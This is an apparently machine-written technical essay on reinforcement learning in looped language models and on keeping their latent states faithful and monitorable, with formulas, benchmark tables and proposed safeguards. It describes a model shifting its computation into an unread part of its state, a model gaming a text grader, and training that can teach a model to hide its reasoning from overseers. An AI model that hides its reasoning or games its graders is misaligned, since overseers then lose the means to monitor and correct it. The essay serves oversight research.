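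$$\nabla_\theta J_{\text{task}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[A \sum_j \nabla_\theta \log p^{(T)}(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})\Big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $x$ for the question, $y_j$ for the answer's tokens and $T$ for the last iteration. Readings from earlier iterations don't appear in this formula, but they depend on the same weights. An update of size $\eta$ changes the log-probability of a token $v$ in the reading after iteration $t$ by about

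$$\eta\ \nabla_\theta \log p^{(t)}(v) \cdot \nabla_\theta J_{\text{task}}.$$

This product will rarely be exactly zero, and the task reward does nothing to restore the reading. Further training can change what the iterations predict, as in the reasoning-tuned Ouro models, which mostly predict text worse with more iterations.

A state reward $r$ scores the latent states themselves:

$$\nabla_\theta J_{\text{state}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \Big(\frac{\partial h^{(t)}}{\partial \theta}\Big)^{\!\top} \nabla_{h^{(t)}}\, r\Big].$$

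This works if the reward changes smoothly with the state, as a classifier's output does, but a right-or-wrong score doesn't. *SLPO* (2026) explains that GRPO, the usual alternative, fails too because it needs the probability of each sampled step. A model that reasons in words samples each token from known probabilities, but a latent state has no such probability. A developer can supply one by adding random noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to the original state $\mu$, which gives a noisy state $h$. The gradient is then $\mathbb{E}\big[A\,(\partial \mu / \partial \theta)^{\top}(h-\mu)/\sigma^2\big]$, where $A$ is the advantage, and it moves the state toward the noisy versions that led to good answers.

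A text reward $m(z)$ scores the text $z$ that a decoder $D_\phi$ produces from a state. It has two gradients, one for the model and one for the decoder:

$$\nabla_\theta J_{\text{text}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[m(z)\Big(\frac{\partial h}{\partial \theta}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_h \log D_\phi(z \mid h)\Big], \qquad \nabla_\phi J_{\text{text}} = \mathbb{E}\big[m(z)\,\nabla_\phi \log D_\phi(z \mid h)\big].$$

Training can raise this reward by changing the state or by changing how the decoder describes it. The gradient for either change does not depend on whether later iterations use what the text describes.

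### A state with an unread part

A small linear example shows how a readable number can lose its connection with the answer. For questions of the form $(a+b) \times 2 - 4$, suppose the state after the first iteration consists of two numbers, $u$ and $v$. The language head reads $u$ and doesn't respond to $v$. The readable part holds the sum, $u = a+b$, and the unread part happens to hold a larger copy, $v = 3(a+b)$. The remaining iterations compute

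$$\text{answer} = \alpha u + \beta v - 4.$$

The decoding loss, $(u - (a+b))^2$, is zero for any $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The task loss, the squared error of the answer, is zero whenever $\alpha + 3\beta = 2$. Both losses are therefore zero for a model that computes its answer from the readable number ($\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 0$) and for one that does not use it ($\alpha = 0$, $\beta = 2/3$).

Suppose a developer starts from $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 0$ and trains the model on a new task that multiplies the sum by 4. To keep the example simple, only $\alpha$ and $\beta$ can change. Their gradients are proportional to $u$ and $v$, so $\beta$ moves three times as fast as $\alpha$, and training settles at $\alpha = 2.2$ and $\beta = 0.6$. For 9 + 8, the readable part contributes 37.4 and the unread part 30.6. Subtracting 4 from their total of 68 gives the correct answer, 64. The head still shows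 17 and the decoding loss is still zero, but the unread part now contributes 45% of the total.

Changing the readable 17 to 14 shows the effect of the new training. Before that training, the edit lowered the answer by 6, the correct amount. Afterward, it should lower the answer by 12 but lowers it by only 6.6. Training made the model rely more on the unread copy because that copy was the larger signal, although the reward didn't favor hiding anything.

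In a real model, $v$ could lie along any direction that the head barely responds to, and a normalized head always ignores at least one direction, the readout blind spot. In Zhang and Chen's looped models, the states usually still decoded to the right fact after accuracy had fallen, so a state can stay readable after it stops being useful.

### Spreading the task reward over every iteration

Reinforcement learning did little for Ouro at first. Williams and Tureci (2026), in *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome*, blame the fact that GRPO applies its reward only to the last iteration's prediction. Their method, RLTT (short for "Reward Latent Thought Trajectories"), applies it to the head's output after every iteration:

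$$\nabla_\theta J_{\text{RLTT}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[A \sum_j \sum_{t=1}^{T} \omega_t\, \nabla_\theta \log p^{(t)}(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})\Big].$$

The weights $\omega_t$ add up to one. This is still a task reward, because $A$ depends only on whether the final answer is correct, but it acts directly on every state. At each state it amounts to Ouro's per-iteration loss multiplied by the advantage, with the model's own answer as the target text. Training makes every iteration more likely to predict the token the model wrote when the answer is correct, and less likely when it is wrong.

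Williams and Tureci trained the two reasoning-tuned Ouro models on competition mathematics for 140 steps, always with four iterations. The table gives accuracy in percent. AIME and BeyondAIME contain hard competition problems, and GPQA contains multiple-choice science questions.

| Test | 1.4B, before | 1.4B, GRPO | 1.4B, RLTT | 2.6B, before | 2.6B, GRPO | 2.6B, RLTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
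| MATH-500 | 73.2 | 77.4 | 81.2 | 75.6 | 79.0 | 86.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 26.7 | 13.3 | 16.7 | 33.3 |
| AIME 2026 | 13.3 | 16.7 | 20.0 | 6.7 | 16.7 | 26.7 |
| BeyondAIME | 4.0 | 6.0 | 12.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 16.0 |
| GPQA | 12.1 | 14.7 | 26.8 | 18.7 | 19.7 | 38.4 |

On the four mathematics tests, RLTT beat GRPO by an average of 5.8 points in the smaller model and 10.9 in the larger. The choice of weights made little difference. The larger model scored 85.0% on MATH-500 with uniform weights and 86.0% with weights from Ouro's exit gate.

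Much of the gain comes from finishing sooner. The models trained with GRPO wrote longer solutions and often ran out of tokens, which probably explains why they scored below the 25% expected from guessing on GPQA. On MATH-500, the larger model's lead over GRPO fell from 36 points with a 1,024-token limit to 9 points with a 4,096-token limit.

RLTT never rewarded brevity, yet its models' written reasoning became much shorter. That could matter to an overseer, since OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* finds that longer chains of thought are generally more monitorable, and shorter reasoning accounts for most of GPT-6 Astra's lower monitorability. But the missing text isn't always informative. When Williams and Tureci asked how many ways there are to color eight regions of an octagon, the RLTT and GRPO versions both found the right formula and the answer 6,564, but the GRPO version then rechecked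 the result many times.

Williams and Tureci didn't measure readability before or after training. Their closest test was running the trained models with fewer iterations. With two iterations, the larger model scored 81.2% on MATH-500 after RLTT and 66.2% after GRPO. The head can therefore turn the second iteration's states into good output, but this doesn't show that those states decode to reasoning steps.

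Williams and Tureci also compared the state after each iteration with the final state, using a similarity score with a maximum of 1. The first three iterations scored 0.849, 0.869 and 0.978 after RLTT, and 0.836, 0.788 and 0.974 after GRPO. They take the steady rise after RLTT as a sign that its iterations still refine the state instead of jumping straight to the final one. But the score covers the whole state, including anything the head doesn't use, so it can't show whether the readable part is the part that matters.

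Judging by its design, RLTT should keep early states more decodable than GRPO does, because every state still gets a gradient directly through the head. But RLTT shares the main weakness of Ouro's original training, which is that the target is always the output token and never an intermediate step.

### Rewarding earlier predictions

Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LoopRPT*, also reward Ouro's individual iterations, but they use ordinary next-token prediction instead of finished answers. They compare each iteration with a slowly updated copy of the model, the teacher. If the teacher would stop at iteration $t_{\text{ref}}$, the reward for iteration $k$ is

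$$R(k) = \log p^{(k)}(x_{i+1}) - \log p_{\text{teacher}}^{(t_{\text{ref}})}(x_{i+1}) - \lambda\,(k - t_{\text{ref}}).$$

Suppose the teacher stops at iteration 3 and gives the correct token a probability of 0.5, and $\lambda$ is 0.1. A probability of 0.6 at iteration 2 then gets a reward of 0.28, and a probability of 0.7 at iteration 4 gets 0.24. The earlier prediction gets the higher reward even though it is less accurate. Training also adds noise to the states and samples where to stop, so that the exit gate can learn from the reward. It concentrates on tokens that are hard for the teacher to predict.

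With this training, the 2.6-billion-parameter Ouro's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 81.8% to 85.4%. On the hardest group of tokens, its accuracy with early stopping rose from 34.4% to 37.2%, while the average number of iterations fell from 3.51 to 2.28. Using fewer iterations helps an overseer by reducing the hidden computation behind each token, but it also leaves fewer points at which to read the states.

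Wang and colleagues cite another early study of post-training in looped models, a September 2026 post by Nick Kuhn, evhu and Alek Westover. According to its title, deep recurrent models are less robustly monitorable than ordinary ones in one setting. The result concerns the models' written chain of thought, not text decoded from their states.

### Scoring latent states with a classifier

Du, Dong and Ning (2025), in *Latent Thinking Optimization*, used a state reward on Huginn without changing its weights. Because Huginn starts each loop from random noise, it can take different paths through its latent states on the same question. Du and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict from such a path whether the answer would be correct. The classifier was almost perfect on SVAMP's simple math problems and had an AUROC of about 0.8 on a set of Python programming problems.

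They then use the classifier's output as the reward $r$ for choosing among $N$ sampled paths. If $r_{\max}$ is the highest reward in the sample, the method draws paths at random and accepts each with probability

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{r - r_{\max}}{\beta}\right).$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, for example, a path that scores 0.7 when the best scores 0.9 has about a 14% chance of being accepted. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the method always picks the top-scoring path. Du and colleagues advise against that because strict selection would favor paths that the classifier wrongly rates highly.

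Accuracy rose from 32.6% to 38.5% on GSM8K, from 26.5% to 30.5% on a variant of it, and by about two points on SVAMP, commonsense questions and programming. Du and colleagues measured accuracy and the geometry of the states, but not whether a decoder could read them. But the weights didn't change, so any given state decodes exactly as it did before. Selection can only change how often each kind of path occurs. If Huginn takes a certain kind of path once in 1,000 runs, choosing from 20 samples can make it appear at most once in 50.

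Training the weights to raise the classifier's score would remove that limit. It would also change the states that the classifier scores, possibly in ways that exploit its mistakes. The classifier gives only a score, without an explanation, so an overseer would have little information to work with if the score stopped tracking correctness.

### Rewarding the decoded text

Ren (2025), in *LSRL*, gave Huginn a text reward. The method decodes the state after each of eight iterations into a passage of text, and GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, grades every passage for its quality $q_k$ and its mathematical progress $g_k$. Both grades range from 0 to 1 after rescaling, and the total reward is

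$$R = 0.7 \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{correct}] + 0.3 \sum_{k=1}^{8} 0.99^{\,k-1}\, \frac{q_k + g_k}{2}.$$

Under the formula, the eight passages can contribute up to 2.3 to the reward and a correct answer only 0.7, although Ren describes this balance as favoring the outcome. The reward enters GRPO's usual gradient for the final answer, with no gradient passing through the decoder, so high grades reinforce the answer that came with the graded passages.

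After training on 500 problems, Huginn's accuracy on GSM8K with eight iterations rose from 13.5% to 17.8%. When training rewarded only the final answer, accuracy rose to 14.5%. With four iterations, grading the passages made almost no difference, perhaps because the states contained too little to grade.

The decoded text also looked better in the example Ren gives. John cuts down 30 trees, gets 25 planks from each, uses 15 planks per table, sells the tables for $300 each and pays $3,000 for labor. Before training, the text from the first iteration was boilerplate about "basic concepts". After training, it included the correct total of 750 planks. By the third iteration, the text had John selling every plank for $300 and making a profit of $222,000, but the final answer was $12,000, which is correct. Either the later iterations corrected the mistake or the third passage never described what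 the model was computing.

Ren didn't test which. According to the paper, the grader sometimes overrates wrong arithmetic, which lets the model "game" the reward early in the loop. Better grades are weak evidence of faithfulness because the grader scores the text's quality as mathematics and has no access to what later iterations use.

### Safeguards during training

The simplest safeguard is to keep decoded text out of the reward. Training a model not to express problematic reasoning can teach it to hide that reasoning and continue the behavior, although *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought* notes that this doesn't happen in every setting.

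If the decoded text is left out of the reward, training no longer optimizes it directly, but the task reward can still change it as a side effect. Written reasoning seems to withstand such side effects fairly well, since *Monitoring Monitorability* finds that reinforcement learning doesn't materially reduce its monitorability, even in frontier models. That result may not carry over to latent states, because a model continues from the tokens it writes but usually doesn't use the text decoded from a middle iteration.

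Text can also enter the reward by accident, as happened when OpenAI graded some models' chains of thought. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* explains that an average monitorability score could fail to detect a model learning to stop mentioning misaligned goals while the rest of its reasoning stayed the same. Redwood thinks OpenAI's staff may have read enough transcripts to rule this out, but the public evidence does not rule it out.

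Ren's experiment includes the right pair of recurrent-depth models for testing this safeguard, one trained with graded text and one without. But Ren compared only their accuracy, so the effect on faithfulness is untested.

Freezing the decoder prevents training from changing how it turns a state into text. Ren partly did this by freezing Huginn's coda and language head and training only a small set of weights added to the core. But each new token in a decoded passage needs its own latent state, so the trained core presumably helped produce the passages too. Even if the whole decoder is frozen, training can still change the states to suit it.

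A held-out decoder, one not used in the reward, gives the developer a second reading to compare. It can go out of date as the model changes, so the developer would also need to fit a fresh copy to the new states. If the old copy fails and the fresh one works, the format has probably changed but the content is still there. No published work appears to have tried this while training a recurrent-depth model. Comparing decoders also wouldn't catch the problem in the linear example, where any decoder of $u$ would keep returning 17.

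RLTT suggests a related safeguard. Williams and Tureci penalize the model for drifting from a frozen copy of itself, but they compare only the last iteration's predictions. A developer could compare all of them:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \omega_t\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p^{(t)} \,\Vert\, p_{\text{ref}}^{(t)}\big).$$

This would keep every reading close to its original meaning but would use more memory. To store the log-probabilities from every iteration, RLTT already had to halve the number of tokens each processor handled at once. The penalty would still let the unread part of the state change.

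Only repeated faithfulness tests address that part directly. At regular points during training, a developer would edit the decoded content and check whether the answer still changed by the right amount.

Researchers don't seem to have repeated such edits during the reinforcement learning of a recurrent-depth model. Fatima's probes scored perfectly both before and after such training, which shows why a developer needs to test before training as well as after. The model also has to be capable enough for the test to be informative. Huginn rarely made meaningful use of the hints in the prompt when Wang and colleagues tried their monitorability tests on it.

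In an issue brief, the Frontier Model Forum recommends using monitorability scores to guide choices of algorithms, data and architecture, even if that means rejecting a change that would make a model slightly more capable. If developers use faithfulness tests this way, they start optimizing for the tests. Choosing the best of 20 training runs by test score favors runs that happen to do well on that test, just as Du and colleagues' method favors paths that their classifier overrates. Developers would need to reserve some test questions and types of edit for a final check.
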